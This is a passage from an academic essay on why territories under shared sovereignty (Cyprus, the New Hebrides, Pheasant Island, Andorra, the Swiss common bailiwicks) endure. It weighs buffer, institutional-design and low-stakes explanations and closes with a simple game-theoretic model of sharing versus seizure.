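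This history is hard to explain on the low-stakes view. In the New Hebrides and on Canton, a partner that seized the territory would have damaged a valuable alliance. The Byzantines and the caliphate were at war for much of the period, so they often had no peace to lose and risked little by breaking the agreement. If Cyprus was worth anything, something else must have deterred them from taking it.

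Lynch's explanation combines both views. The island's position gave each empire a reason to keep influence there and limit the other's, but Cyprus wasn't important enough for either to fight a long and costly war over sole control. Lynch also suggests that neither wanted to endanger the island's farming, shipping and shipbuilding. The clauses that kept the Cypriots out of the fighting fit the buffer view well, because they were meant to stop either side from gaining an ally. But both empires used Cyprus as a staging post for naval attacks on each other, so it was closer to neutral ground than to a barrier.

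Zavagno puts more weight on force, arguing that neither side was strong enough to impose its will. How the sharing ended supports this. The Byzantines recovered Crete from its Arab rulers in 961 and captured Tarsus, a base for raids on their territory, in 965. They took Cyprus at about the same time. The island was still as useful as a buffer, but the Byzantines no longer needed to share it. For most of the preceding period, each side may have shared the island less because it preferred to than because it could not hold it against the other.

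### Joint rule or no man's land

Historians disagree about whether the two empires really ruled Cyprus jointly. On their land frontier in the Taurus Mountains, both sides created a no man's land. Some inhabitants fled the raids, and governments resettled others and destroyed their towns so that the enemy could not use them. Older histories of Cyprus describe a similar decline after the Arab raids, with ruined cities and little government.

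Archaeologists have since found much evidence against that picture. Panayides and Jacobs report that Cypriot workshops kept making cooking pots and amphorae into the eighth century, and that builders repaired churches and put up new ones. At Soloi, on the north coast, an inscription records that the bishop had restored the church complex by 655, a few years after the raids. Zavagno points out that Byzantine and Arab coins both circulated on the island and that Arabic inscriptions at Paphos span about a century.

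Zavagno therefore calls Cyprus a "middle ground" rather than a no man's land. The historian Richard White coined the term for the region around the Great Lakes where Europeans and Native Americans had to accommodate each other. A middle ground can exist only where power is roughly balanced, each side wants what the other has, and neither can compel the other. It need not be peaceful. In Zavagno's account, local notables kept the middle ground on Cyprus working by negotiating between the empires, and three Cypriot aristocrats joined an imperial mission to the caliph to bring deported islanders home.

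Other specialists also reject "condominium". Evangelos Chrysos traces the term to nineteenth-century colonialist historians, in a chapter reviewed in *Centering Cyprus in Late Antiquity* (Nasrallah 2025). Georgios Deligiannakis accepts that Cypriots paid tribute to both empires for almost three hundred years but gives a much gloomier account of the result. In his view, neutrality allowed Arab merchants and sailors to take over the island's maritime trade, while local Christians lost their livelihoods or worked under surveillance.

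It is also unclear how equally the two empires shared Cyprus. Dikigoropoulos (1961), in *Cyprus betwixt Greeks and Saracens, A.D. 647-965*, concluded that whichever empire was stronger controlled the island for some sixty years after 649. Signs of Byzantine control include extensive repairs to public buildings between 680 and 688, just before or around the time of the treaty. Zavagno finds that the caliphate's political influence was greatest in the later seventh century, but that the Byzantine administration and church were largely undisturbed from the early eighth century. Officials on the island used lead seals with Byzantine titles, and its bishops attended church councils in the empire.

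The evidence for a joint administration is thin. Nothing suggests that the two empires had a common governor, court or treasury in Cyprus, whereas Britain and France had a Joint Court in the New Hebrides. The empires shared revenue and claimed similar rights, while Cypriots with Byzantine titles did much of the governing. One contemporary source, the life of St Constantine the Jew, does describe a form of joint rule. It relates that Muslims entered a Cypriot church while the saint was praying there, because they "had part in the government of Cyprus".

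Cyprus was a condominium only in a loose sense, like Canton, because the agreement divided the revenue but left sovereignty vague. The emperor and the caliph could each tell his subjects that the island was his, or at least that it paid him tribute. Such vagueness is useful in a buffer because neither ruler has to concede anything to the other in public.

### Keeping a third power out of the New Hebrides

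Partners can also share a territory to keep it from another power. Britain and France set up a joint naval commission in 1887 to protect their citizens in the New Hebrides, and they agreed not to intervene there separately. Their navies patrolled the islands, but the islands legally belonged to no state, and as Samuels points out, the convention did not prevent another power from taking them.

The condominium closed this gap. Samuels quotes the general instructions that Britain and France sent to their high commissioners on 29 August 1907. The two governments explained that they wished to secure their own paramount rights, and that by assuming jurisdiction together they would "provide against the possible appearance of a third Power". They did not name a country, but Germany was the obvious candidate, since it already held north-eastern New Guinea and western Samoa.

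This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because the governments were explaining the purpose of the arrangement to the officials who had to run it. It shows that they valued the islands partly because of what another state might do with them. But that motive doesn't fully explain why they shared them. Dividing the archipelago would also have kept Germany out, and the three powers in Samoa had settled their rivalry that way in 1899. The threat of a third power gave Britain and France a reason to claim the islands quickly, but they shared them because neither would give way and their settlers were mixed together.

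Timing is a further problem, because the wish to keep out a third power helps to explain how the New Hebrides condominium began but explains little about its last decades. Australia, New Zealand and Japan seized Germany's Pacific colonies in 1914, only seven years after the instructions. Japan later became a serious threat to the region, and in 1942 the United States, with both partners' consent, built a large base on Santo to fight it. After 1945 no outside power was likely to annex the New Hebrides, yet Britain and France kept their condominium for another 35 years.

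A shared fear of outsiders is also less dangerous than the Cyprus partners' fear of each other. If the threat comes from Germany, Britain does not become safer by expelling France, because it loses a partner that helps keep Germany out. The partners are therefore much less tempted to strike first, at least while they remain on good terms.

### Pheasant Island after the diplomats left

France and Spain used the river Bidasoa as neutral ground long before they agreed to jointly own an island in it. In 1526 Spain released the captive French king, Francis I, in midstream in exchange for two of his sons. In 1615 the two courts exchanged royal brides on the river. Each side could approach from its own bank, with the same number of attendants, and neither had to enter the other's kingdom.

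Pheasant Island served the same purpose in 1659, when Cardinal Mazarin of France and Luis de Haro of Spain met there about two dozen times to end a war that began in 1635. They signed the Treaty of the Pyrenees on 7 November. The following June, Philip IV of Spain handed over his daughter Maria Theresa there, who was to marry Louis XIV. The conference building had two matching halves, each with its own bridge, and the frontier ran through the middle of the room where the delegations met. The negotiators thus divided the island between them for protocol, and its use as a meeting place did not require joint sovereignty.

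Courts went on exchanging princesses on the island into the eighteenth century. In January 1722 a Spanish infanta promised to the young Louis XV crossed it into France, and a French princess promised to the heir to the Spanish throne crossed it into Spain. Railways, permanent embassies and the decline of dynastic marriage later removed any need for such a place. In 1856, more than a century after its diplomatic use had ended, France and Spain agreed to hold the island undivided. They added the present rotation in 1901, with Spain in charge from February to July and France from August to January.

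A function that had already ended can explain why the partners chose joint ownership, but it cannot have kept the condominium going for 170 years. The treaty of 1856 refers to the many historical memories that the island holds for both nations, and commits the two governments to share the cost of protecting it from the river. In 1861 they put up a monument to the peace of 1659. Joint ownership also meant that the negotiators did not have to award the island to one side when they fixed the rest of the boundary in the Bidasoa.

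Pheasant Island may mean more as a monument to peace between France and Spain when they share it than if one had taken it from the other. If so, neither would gain anything by seizing the island, and doing so might destroy the only thing that made it worth having. This differs from a buffer, where each side fears what the other could do with the territory, and it applies to very few places. The low-stakes view can also account for everything that has happened on the island since 1856, because no French or Spanish government has needed to deny the other an uninhabited islet that erosion threatens to wash away.

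### Why buffer states often disappear

Research on buffer states appears to contradict the buffer view. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal used statistical models of survival to compare states lying between two rivals with other states since 1816. The buffer states were more likely to lose their independence. If being useful to both neighbours protected a territory, buffer states should have been among the safest.

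In Fazal's explanation, both rivals might prefer the state between them to remain independent, but neither can trust the other to leave it alone, and the one that moves second may find its enemy on its border. In this situation, seizure is worth *u* + *d* rather than *u*/2. Korea, which lay between Japan and its rivals China and Russia, is a clear example. Japan fought both of them over it and annexed it in 1910.

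A defender of the buffer view can reply that a condominium differs from an independent state between two rivals. Japan annexed Korea without taking land from China or Russia, but a state that seizes a condominium takes territory its partner already owns jointly, removes the partner's officials and police, and takes its revenue. The partner is more likely to notice preparations and has a better legal and political case for resisting. There may also be no local government that can invite one side in against the other.

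Two small borderlands fit this reply. Norway and Russia both taxed a district on their Arctic frontier from 1684 until they divided it by treaty in 1826. Spain and Portugal partitioned the Couto Misto, a group of villages on their border, in 1864. Neither territory went entirely to one country. But both places were poor and remote, so low stakes would explain their peaceful division equally well.

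Kraków is a harder case for this view. In 1815 Austria, Prussia and Russia made it a free city under their joint protection, partly because none of them would let another have it. It was not a condominium, since the three powers did not hold sovereignty over it, but they had rights there and had guaranteed its status. After a Polish uprising there in 1846, Austria annexed the city with the agreement of the other two. All three had come to fear Polish nationalism more than they feared each other, and the city's value as a buffer could not protect it once they agreed among themselves.

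A share in a territory can also make the territory easier to seize, because the partner may already have soldiers, officials and maps there, as Britain had in Sudan. Joint ownership gives each partner more to defend but also a better position to attack from, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Cyprus lasted longest of the buffers considered here and most resembles a buffer state. Its people made their own agreement with Mu'awiya, paid both empires and lived largely under local notables and bishops. Muslim officials worried constantly about which side the islanders favoured, much as rivals worry about the government of a state between them. The reply to Fazal is therefore weakest for Cyprus, the case that seems to support the buffer view best. The sea and the two navies, each able to raid the island but unable to keep the other away, better explain why the arrangement lasted.

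## The view that they last because of good rules

Cyprus apparently had little joint administration. Two other old condominiums, Andorra and the common bailiwicks of Switzerland, had written rules about who could judge, tax and govern, and when. On the design view, such rules make a condominium last. The New Hebrides are an obvious difficulty for this view, since they lasted 74 years with very clumsy institutions. But good design may be necessary only in harder conditions.

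### Samuels's model condominium

Samuels makes the fullest case that condominiums last because of good design, blaming past failures on haste, poor planning and unequal partners, as in Sudan, rather than on shared sovereignty itself.

Samuels also argues that some supposed failures were never condominiums. One is Memel, a Baltic port that Germany gave up after the First World War. France, Britain, Italy and Japan held authority over it until Lithuanian partisans rose in January 1923, and a month later the four powers agreed to hand it to Lithuania. Samuels treats Memel as a League of Nations mandate. But an earlier footnote in the same article describes territories ceded in the peace treaties as temporary condominiums of the Allies. If the footnote is right, Memel belongs among the failures.

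In Samuels's model condominium, the partners have equal authority and agree in advance on details such as citizenship, voting, courts, money, defence and freedom of movement. They make laws openly, because residents will often distrust at least one of them. Locally chosen officials run daily affairs, while the partners protect their interests at a higher level. Disputes can go to outside judges as well as to the territory's own courts. Foreign governments or international organisations give both partners reasons to keep the agreement.

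Parts of this plan have little to do with rules. Samuels suggests that each partner should believe it could lose the whole territory and that only a condominium guarantees it any control. That belief would change what the partners expect to gain and lose, regardless of their institutions. It could also tempt either partner to strike first, as can happen with a buffer.

Samuels also recommends an "action-forcing event", such as a threat by outsiders to act if the partners refuse to negotiate. But such a threat is likely to make negotiators hurry, and Samuels blames haste for many past failures. The evidence for the model's other recommendation, a shared ideology, is weak. Samuels says it helped Austria and Prussia in Schleswig-Holstein, but the two countries were at war within two years.

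Samuels finds that only one recent proposal for a condominium, the one for Brčko, received serious attention. Brčko is a town in northern Bosnia on the route between Serbia and what was then Serb-held western Bosnia. The Dayton peace talks of 1995 nearly failed because no delegation would give it up. The negotiators left the decision to an arbitral tribunal, which chose a condominium. Brčko shows that outsiders can make two sides share a place that both badly want, although the two sides there are halves of one state.

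### Ostrom's eight principles

For more detail, Samuels turns to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage pastures, forests and irrigation water that overuse can ruin. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. In each, the users made and policed their own rules, in at least one case for more than a thousand years. Ostrom drew eight principles from these cases, and Samuels suggests that each may be indispensable to a condominium. The table gives an example of each principle from a shared territory.

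| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The three states around the Gulf of Fonseca share its waters except for a three-mile strip along each coast |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Fish cross the middle of a stream, so Prussia and the Netherlands auctioned the catch and shared the proceeds |
| Collective choice: those bound by the rules help to change them | Envoys of the Swiss cantons met every year and could amend the rules for their governors |
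| Monitoring | The same envoys examined each governor's accounts |
| Graduated sanctions | If a Swiss governor had bought his post, the other cantons first asked his canton to name someone else, and could then refuse to swear him in |
| Ways to resolve conflicts | Britain and the United States agreed to let an arbitrator settle disputes over airport fees on Canton |
| Freedom to organise | From 1419 the Andorrans had permission to hold a yearly assembly |
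| Nested layers of organisation | Andorra had councils for neighbourhoods, parishes and the whole country, all under its two lords |

In Ostrom's villages, the people who made the rules also used the pasture or the canal. In a condominium, both the partners who own it and the residents have an interest in the rules, but a rule that serves one group may do nothing for the other. The Swiss envoys could amend the rules every year, but the people of the bailiwicks had no vote.

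The New Hebrides condominium also suggests that not all eight principles are indispensable, since it went for decades without a neutral judge or an elected assembly.

### The Andorran settlement of 1278

Andorra's rules were far simpler than those in Samuels's model. alto.ad's *Historian* (2025), a news report on a lecture by the historian Albert Villaró, describes the 1278 settlement, known as a paréage (an agreement to share a lordship), which ended nearly a century of conflict between the bishopric of Urgell and the family of the counts of Foix. Technically, the settlement was an arbitral award binding on Bishop Pere d'Urtx, Count Roger Bernat and their successors.

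According to *Els senyors d'Andorra, els coprínceps*, a history published by Andorra's parliament, the Consell General, the king of Aragon had pressed for a settlement because he wanted no more rebellions in his kingdom. Andorra's lords, too, had therefore been pushed to act. Three of the award's twelve clauses dealt specifically with Andorra, and each removed a way for one lord to gain at the other's expense.

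The bishop's bailiff and the count's bailiff had to judge all cases together, from capital crimes to petty disputes. Medieval lords regarded the power to judge capital crimes as a chief mark of lordship, so a lord who heard such cases alone could gradually have become the sole ruler. The clause requiring joint justice prevented this, and it also stopped either lord from using his own court to punish the other's supporters.

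The drawback was that the court needed officers from both lords. In May 1364 representatives of the Andorran parishes complained that neither lord's officer had come to hold court and that court officials were ignoring local customs. The record, published by the Consell General, shows that they sought to appeal to the bishop and the count. The two lords also shared a notary, Ramon Elies, who signed a deed of December 1381, also published by the Consell General, as public notary of Andorra for both of them. Two rival notaries could have produced conflicting records of who owned what.

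Andorra's two lords took turns collecting the *quèstia*, the tribute that the Andorrans owed, so they could not both send collectors to a household in the same year. They never had to agree on a total and divide it. They only had to know whose year it was, whereas the emperor and the caliph, who split the taxes of Cyprus equally, needed some idea of how much the island had paid.

Andorra's two lords each agreed not to use Andorran men against the other. Without this clause, a lord who won the Andorrans' loyalty could have used them to fight his partner, so each would have had a reason to recruit them first. The Cypriots' promise to stay out of the fighting between their two overlords served a similar purpose.

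This third clause also makes it harder to separate design from low stakes. It limited what either lord could do with Andorra, which made the territory less useful to seize and less dangerous in the other's hands. Good rules can therefore lower the stakes, so if neither partner later had much to gain, that may be an effect of the rules.

### Rival accounts of Andorra's survival

Villaró attributes Andorra's survival to the equality of its lords, and says the settlement kept it from becoming just another Pyrenean valley. *Asymmetrical “Cosenyoriu”*, a study of the shared lordship up to the early sixteenth century, stresses inequality instead, arguing that differences in how the two lords used their power helped Andorra become autonomous. For example, it was the bishop, Francesc de Tovia, who granted the Andorrans their yearly assembly on 11 February 1419. The two accounts are compatible if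 the lords had equal rights on paper but one took more interest in Andorra.

Perkins (2014), in *Edification from the Andorran Model*, asks why Andorra's condominium lasted so long and is optimistic about using condominiums in current land disputes. That optimism is justified only if Andorra survived because of its rules, since a place like Jerusalem could adopt those rules but couldn't reproduce the poverty and isolation of a medieval mountain valley.

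Poverty and mountains clearly helped Andorra's condominium last. Soler Parício's *De la consuetud a l'Estat de dret* describes a country of herders, small iron forges and smugglers. In the nineteenth century, competition from Catalan and French factories ruined the forges, and many young Andorrans emigrated. Soler Parício uses poverty and isolation mainly to explain why Andorra's institutions changed so slowly, but they also help explain why neither partner tried to conquer the country.

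However, the co-princes, as the two lords came to be known, did take an interest in Andorra. In 1866 they blocked a casino that the General Council, the successor to the assembly of 1419, had approved. In 1894 Bishop Salvador Casañas tried to represent Andorra abroad on his own. When the Council objected, he taxed Andorran goods entering Spain, excommunicated the Andorran authorities and withdrew the clergy. The Council complained to Pope Leo XIII, and Casañas then negotiated an end to the dispute.

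Soler Parício argues that over the next few decades each co-prince tried to draw Andorra towards France or Spain by paying for services and infrastructure. The Andorrans accepted help from both and tried not to let either win, a tactic known as *fer-se l'andorrà*, roughly "playing the Andorran". This rivalry is consistent with low stakes, since both co-princes used cheap methods and neither sent an army, but not with the idea that they had forgotten Andorra.

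Self-government gave influential Andorrans a reason to protect the arrangement. Before the electoral reform of 1866, only the heads of the richer households could sit on the Council. They also controlled the common land and opposed any change that might threaten their position. A single sovereign might have had less need of them. But the Council could not resist the two co-princes when they agreed. In late 1880, rebels who wanted the casino deposed the Council and claimed authority over Andorra's internal affairs. Within months, a group of Andorrans acting on the co-princes' orders had put down the revolt.

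Having a bishop as one partner also helped. A bishop's office doesn't pass to his children, so no marriage or inheritance could bring both halves of the lordship into one family, although the count's half did reach the French crown that way. A bishop also answers to the pope, so the Andorrans had someone to appeal to in 1894, which they would not have had under two sovereign states.

The rules probably mattered most early on, when two neighbouring lords had just stopped fighting. They don't fully explain why France, once it held the count's share, left the bishop's alone. France was far stronger than any bishop, and its restraint is easier to explain by how little it stood to gain and the risk of a quarrel with Spain. Still, the principle of equality survived long after the two sides had ceased to be equally strong. The 1993 constitution, which Samuels quotes, still gives the co-princes equal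 powers, held "jointly and indivisibly".

### Taking turns in the Swiss bailiwicks

In 1415, several cantons, the small self-governing states of the old Swiss Confederacy, conquered the Aargau from the Habsburgs. Bern and Lucerne kept some parts for themselves, and groups of cantons held the rest in common as bailiwicks, which were districts under an appointed governor. *Common bailiwicks in Switzerland*, an encyclopedia article, lists later acquisitions from the Thurgau in the north-east to Lugano in the south. Most groups had two to twelve members.

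Head (1997), in *Shared Lordship, Authority, and Administration*, describes how the system worked in the County of Baden. A governor ruled for two years as the agent of all eight partners, and then the next canton in a fixed rotation sent its own man, so each canton's turn came every sixteen years. The earliest formal order for a two-year cycle that Head has found dates from 15 July 1435.

The envoys enforced the dates strictly. A 1613 ruling in *Deutsche gemeine Vogteien im Allgemeinen*, part of the published records of the Swiss Diet, barred governors from moving in early and required them to leave promptly when their term ended. Bern's envoys referred the ruling to their own government. Chancery accounts from a bailiwick south of Baden, in Zurlaubiana Acta Helvetica's *Kanzleieinnahmen in den Freien Ämtern* (2018), show that Johann Jakob Meier of Zürich governed for exactly two years,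 from 24 June 1703 to 24 June 1705.

The envoys also audited the governors every year. Swiss Spectator's *The Joint Administration of Aargau* says the Diet came to be held at Baden because the partners needed to meet often about their shared lands. Joint ownership thus helped to create the forum where the cantons also handled other matters, and a canton that seized a bailiwick would have risked its relations with the others on those matters.

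The Diet's decisions for 1618 to 1648, collected under the heading *Deutsche gemeine Vogteien überhaupt*, record that envoys at the audits customarily questioned the governor's clerk about his conduct. In 1642 the envoys noted that a governor's own canton often took his side, which left less money for the other cantons, and they debated whether its envoys should leave the room. They tried this in 1646, Zürich and Bern objected in 1647, and in 1648 most cantons decided that only a governor's relatives had to leave.

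Partners could also overrule a governor. In 1646 the governor of the Thurgau pardoned a man who had beaten his brother-in-law to death and let him return. A majority of the cantons ordered the man out again and reserved such pardons for themselves. Zürich, whose governor had made the decision, protested and then gave way.

The envoys had much less success against corruption. Some cantons charged their own citizens for a governorship. Until 1635 Lucerne demanded a hundred Spanish doubloons from the man it sent to the Freie Ämter, the bailiwick that Meier later governed. Governors recovered such sums by imposing heavy fines on their subjects. In 1632 the envoys renewed a rule against buying the office. It let the other cantons turn away a governor who had done so, and made his home canton pay whatever he owed them. The envoys were still complaining about large payments in 1648.

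The bailiwicks don't seem to have been very profitable. In 1644 the envoys recorded a complaint that high costs left little for the ruling cantons. *Landvogteirechnung der Freien Aemter unter Landvogt Kaspar Elmer von Glarus*, a governor's account for 1660–61, values a year's grain from the Freie Ämter at 291 pounds. In 1619 the envoys had allowed the governor of Baden 200 pounds just for his ceremonial entry into office, including the banquet. Grain was only part of the income, but these figures suggest that the ordinary revenue was modest. Much of the money that governors extracted never reached the cantons' treasuries.

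Low revenue would have helped to keep the peace. One of the eight cantons could have seized Baden and received eight times its share of the revenue, but the gain would still have been too small to be worth making enemies of seven allies. The Swiss bailiwicks therefore support the low-stakes view as well as the design view.

### Religious war among the partners

The Reformation split the cantons into Catholic and Protestant camps, which fought each other in 1531, 1656 and 1712 while continuing to own territory together. The war of 1656 did not change shared rule, according to the encyclopedia article *Canton of Aargau*. The partners were collecting rents again within months in the region where the armies had fought. The governor's account that begins that June, *Landvogteirechnung der Freien Aemter unter Landvogt Jakob Wirz*, records rents in rye and oats from villages there.

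Rotation suited a divided confederation because it protected the minority. The Protestant cantons had fewer votes in most bailiwicks, but they still governed when their turn came. The partners chose clerks by majority vote instead of by rotation, and in 1639 Zürich complained that they had passed over Zürich, Bern, Glarus, Basel and Schaffhausen, all of them Protestant except Glarus, which was mixed. Zürich proposed filling the clerkships by rotation as well.

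The camps also disagreed about when a majority could bind everyone. In 1644 the Protestant envoys argued that a majority should have no more force over the passes in the shared territories than in matters of religion. The rules did not settle the dispute, but the envoys thought the times too dangerous for a confrontation, so they kept the peace by proposing to register a protest and postpone the question.

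Restraint failed in 1712, when Zürich and Bern won the war and, with Glarus, excluded the five other partners from Baden and the Lower Freie Ämter. Bern also gained a share in several bailiwicks where it previously had none. (*Common bailiwicks in Switzerland* dates Bern's share in Baden to 1712 as well, but Head describes a Bernese governor there in 1616.) The winners continued to govern Baden jointly until the French invasion of 1798. Rotation had settled whose turn came next, but it could not keep the five defeated cantons in the partnership.

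Partners could also end a condominium peacefully. Bern and Solothurn held the bailiwicks of Bipp and Bechburg jointly for about half a century, then divided them in 1463, with Bern taking Bipp and Solothurn taking Bechburg.

Shared rule may have been easier on the subjects than the complaints about fines suggest. Head notes that when Swiss peasants rebelled in 1653, nearly all the trouble was in villages that belonged to Bern or Lucerne alone. In the shared parts of the Aargau, the ruling cantons calmed the unrest by collecting their subjects' grievances. The governors there were no more honest, but a peasant with a complaint could take it to seven other cantons that had no stake in the governor's profits.

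### What simple rules do

A simple rule leaves partners little to renegotiate. The Swiss envoys argued for six years about who should leave the room during an audit, and for longer about what counted as buying an office. Both questions required judgement, and Head observes that contemporaries found it hard to tell a governor's legitimate fees from bribes. The order of the cantons and the length of a term, by contrast, required no judgement. France and Spain also use a fixed rotation at Pheasant Island, where each knows when the other takes over.

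Simple rules also make a breach obvious. If Zürich had taken slightly more than its share of Baden's revenue, the other seven cantons would have had to work out whether it had cheated, and by how much, before they could agree on a response. They would have recognised at once that a Zürich governor who refused to leave was breaking the rules. Clear breaches matter more when there are more partners, because each will be reluctant to act without knowing that the others see the same offence.

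Making a breach obvious deters it only if somebody will respond. Rotation also gives each partner sole possession during its turn, so a partner can seize the territory by refusing to leave. Joint offices such as the Andorran court avoid this danger because neither partner can act without the other, but they can stop working if one side stays away. The New Hebrides, which had two of nearly everything, had the safety of joint rule but also much of the deadlock.

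Rotation also encourages each partner to take as much as it can during its turn. A Swiss governor had two years to recover what he had paid for his post, and his canton would not govern the bailiwick again for fourteen years. The people he fined and the next governor bore the cost. Rotation can therefore keep the peace between partners but make government worse for everyone else.

### Villagers and armed states

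Ostrom's eight principles come from small communities of farmers and herders who shared similar needs and long-established customs. Samuels concedes that a condominium has to deal with governments as well as private people and regulate far more than one resource, and calls Ostrom's work only a starting point. Samuels expects condominiums to work best where the population is small and has similar needs, which rules out many territories that states fight over. Samuels adds in a footnote that negotiators will care more about their own interests than about the local population.

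These concessions don't go far enough, because villages and condominiums usually fail in different ways. Samuels takes the main dangers in both to be overuse and free riding, in which a partner benefits without contributing. But a herder who puts too many cows on a common pasture isn't trying to expel the other herders and keep the land. Prussia pushed out its partner and took Schleswig-Holstein, and Germany did the same in Moresnet. Rules designed to limit use may do little to stop one partner from seizing the whole territory.

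Villagers also live under a government. Ostrom's principle that outsiders should respect the users' right to organise assumes that a higher authority exists and could interfere. That authority can also protect the weak, since a farmer who seized a whole canal by force would normally face the courts and police. States that share a condominium have no government above them. Samuels tries to fill this gap with international supervision, which depends on whether other states are willing to act against a powerful partner.

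The partners in the Swiss and Andorran condominiums had more than a set of rules to restrain them. The Swiss cantons are some evidence for the design view, because they had armies and still shared territory for centuries. But they were also small neighbouring communities with sworn alliances and a common Diet, so they were closer to Ostrom's villagers than most states are. In Andorra, a king pressed the lords to settle, and the bishop had a pope above him.

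Samuels would prefer to try the model in the Kuril Islands, which Russia governs and Japan partly claims, because this dispute arouses less passion than others and avoids the usual problems of a land border. Samuels also notes that the two countries once shared Sakhalin, just to the north, though for only twenty years.

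## Does a small prize by itself make sharing stable?

The low-stakes view and Samuels's preference for the Kuril Islands both rest on the assumption that rivals find a place easier to share when they care less about it. But a partner that cares little about a territory also loses little if the sharing ends.

Theorists of war face a similar puzzle. Lake and Wan (2025) describe war as a failure of bargaining, because fighting harms both sides so much that there must be some bargain both would prefer. Two partners already sharing a territory have found such a bargain, but that doesn't explain why each keeps to it when it could take the whole territory.

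### Why the value cancels out

Suppose two partners share an asset that yields *v* each year, and each takes half. If one seizes the asset, it gets all of *v* for one year before the other can respond. A standoff follows, in which the seizer gets only a fraction *p* of *v* each year because the other partner obstructs it. Let *d* be the discount factor (not the harm *d* in the buffer example), which is the weight a partner puts on next year's income compared with this year's. A patient government has a *d* close to 1.

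Sharing for ever is worth *v*/2 + *dv*/2 + *d*²*v*/2 and so on, which adds up to *v*/(2(1 − *d*)). Seizure is worth *v* + *dpv*/(1 − *d*). Sharing is at least as good as seizure if

*v*/(2(1 − *d*)) ≥ *v* + *dpv*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) and dividing by *v* leaves 1/2 ≥ 1 − *d* + *dp*, which rearranges to

*d* ≥ 1/(2(1 − *p*)).

The value of the asset cancels out. If *p* is 0.25, sharing holds when *d* is at least two-thirds, whether the partners share a trout stream or an oilfield. With *d* at 0.5, an asset yielding 8 a year is worth 8 to a partner that shares it and 10 to one that seizes it. If it yields 8 million, the figures are 8 million and 10 million. A small prize reduces the temptation and the penalty in the same proportion, so small stakes alone do not make sharing stable.

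Meeting the condition makes lasting sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each partner expects the other to seize the asset, sharing collapses however patient they are. The standoff doesn't have to be permanent to deter seizure, though. With *d* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.25, three years are enough, even if the partners then go back to sharing.

Several features of the agreement do matter, whatever the asset is worth. One is how quickly a partner can respond to cheating. The political scientist James Fearon's 1998 paper, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, includes a detection lag in its model, which is the time a government can cheat before the other side reacts. In the simpler model here, the lag is the length of one period. A government that discounts the future by a tenth each year has a *d* of 0.73 over three years but 0.66 over four. If *p* is 0.25, sharing is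 therefore stable with a three-year lag but not with a four-year one.

How the partners divide the proceeds also matters. A partner with a share *s* keeps to the deal if *d* is at least (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*). With *p* still at 0.25, a partner that receives 30 per cent needs a *d* of 0.93, compared with 0.67 for one that receives half. Fearon likewise concludes that, between equally powerful states, the one with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

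Equal shares suit equally strong partners. Suppose one partner could get 40 per cent of the value in a standoff and the other only 10 per cent. The stronger partner would need a *d* of 0.83 to be content with half, but a 60–40 split in its favour would satisfy both at a *d* of 0.67.

Rotation can make a breach more tempting, even though it makes one easy to recognise. A partner whose turn is ending gets all of *v* next year if it stays and nothing if it leaves, so the test for stable sharing is stricter. With *p* at 0.25 and one-year turns, rotation needs a *d* of about 0.76, whereas splitting each year's income needs only 0.67.

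### What a fixed cost of breach adds

Now suppose that seizure also costs the seizer a fixed sum *F* outside the territory, such as the loss of an alliance. This is the cost of breach, written *C* earlier, in the special case where the partner pays it once. Sharing then holds if

*F* ≥ *v* × (1/2 − *d*(1 − *p*))/(1 − *d*).

When *d* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.25, *F* must be at least *v*/4. A cost of breach of 100 therefore protects any asset that yields up to 400 a year. If the asset yields 40, a partner that seizes it gains 10 and loses 100. If it yields 1,000, the partner gains 250 and still loses 100, so it seizes the asset.

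The low-stakes view is sound when seizing the territory carries a cost that doesn't shrink with the prize, because a small prize is then less likely to be worth that cost. In 1940 Britain would have alienated the French forces by seizing the New Hebrides whether the islands exported a little copra or a lot. A garrison also costs about the same whether the territory it holds is rich or poor. Damage to a mine during the fighting, however, is a smaller loss if the mine is poor. A cost proportional to *v* makes seizure less attractive for large and small prizes alike.

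Under the formula, the asset's value can also rise a long way without changing how the partners behave. With *F* at 100, they act the same whether it yields 40 or 399. A long peace over an asset yielding 40 would therefore be almost no evidence of how close the arrangement was to breaking.

Partners who are patient enough don't need *F*. If *p* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.9, the right-hand side is negative, and they can share an asset of any value. High value therefore doesn't by itself make sharing unstable, and the survival of a worthless condominium doesn't prove that it lasted because it was worthless.

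A small prize can even make sharing less stable if each partner has to pay to guard its share. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) describes a related problem, in which a state that must arm indefinitely to deter an attack may prefer to fight once to end the threat. President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, when he wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might lead to war or to some form of dictatorship.

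In the sharing model, suppose that guarding a share costs 10 a year, *d* is 0.9, *p* is 0.25, and seizure carries no other cost. Suppose also that the seizer's income in the standoff is already net of its own expenses. Sharing then holds only if the asset yields more than about 57 a year. Below that, guarding costs too much for what it protects. In practice, a partner might stop guarding such a place or leave it, as the United States left Canton.

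### When the value is about to change

So far *v* has been constant. Suppose instead that it shrinks each year to *g* times its previous level, where *g* is less than 1. Each year of delay then multiplies a payment's present value by *dg* instead of *d*, so *dg* replaces *d* throughout. With *d* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.25, sharing without *F* requires *g* to be at least 0.74. Partners who could share a steady income indefinitely could therefore not keep sharing one that lost 30 per cent of its value each year.

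A declining asset therefore differs from one that was never worth much. A poor stream yields a little every year, but a mine nearing exhaustion, as at Moresnet, is worth more now than it will be later, so the partners have less and less future sharing to protect.

A fixed cost of breach can reverse this. If the asset will be worthless next year, *F* has to be at least half of this year's value, because the seizer gains the other partner's half and loses nothing later. An *F* that large is enough however fast the asset declines. As *v* falls while *F* stays the same, *F* eventually becomes large enough to deter seizure, so partners who get through the early years of the decline are unlikely to fight over what is left. For example, if an asset yields 400 this year and its yield halves every year, with *d* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.25, an *F* of 100 is too small in the first year, when the partners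 need 118, but more than enough in the second, when they need 59.

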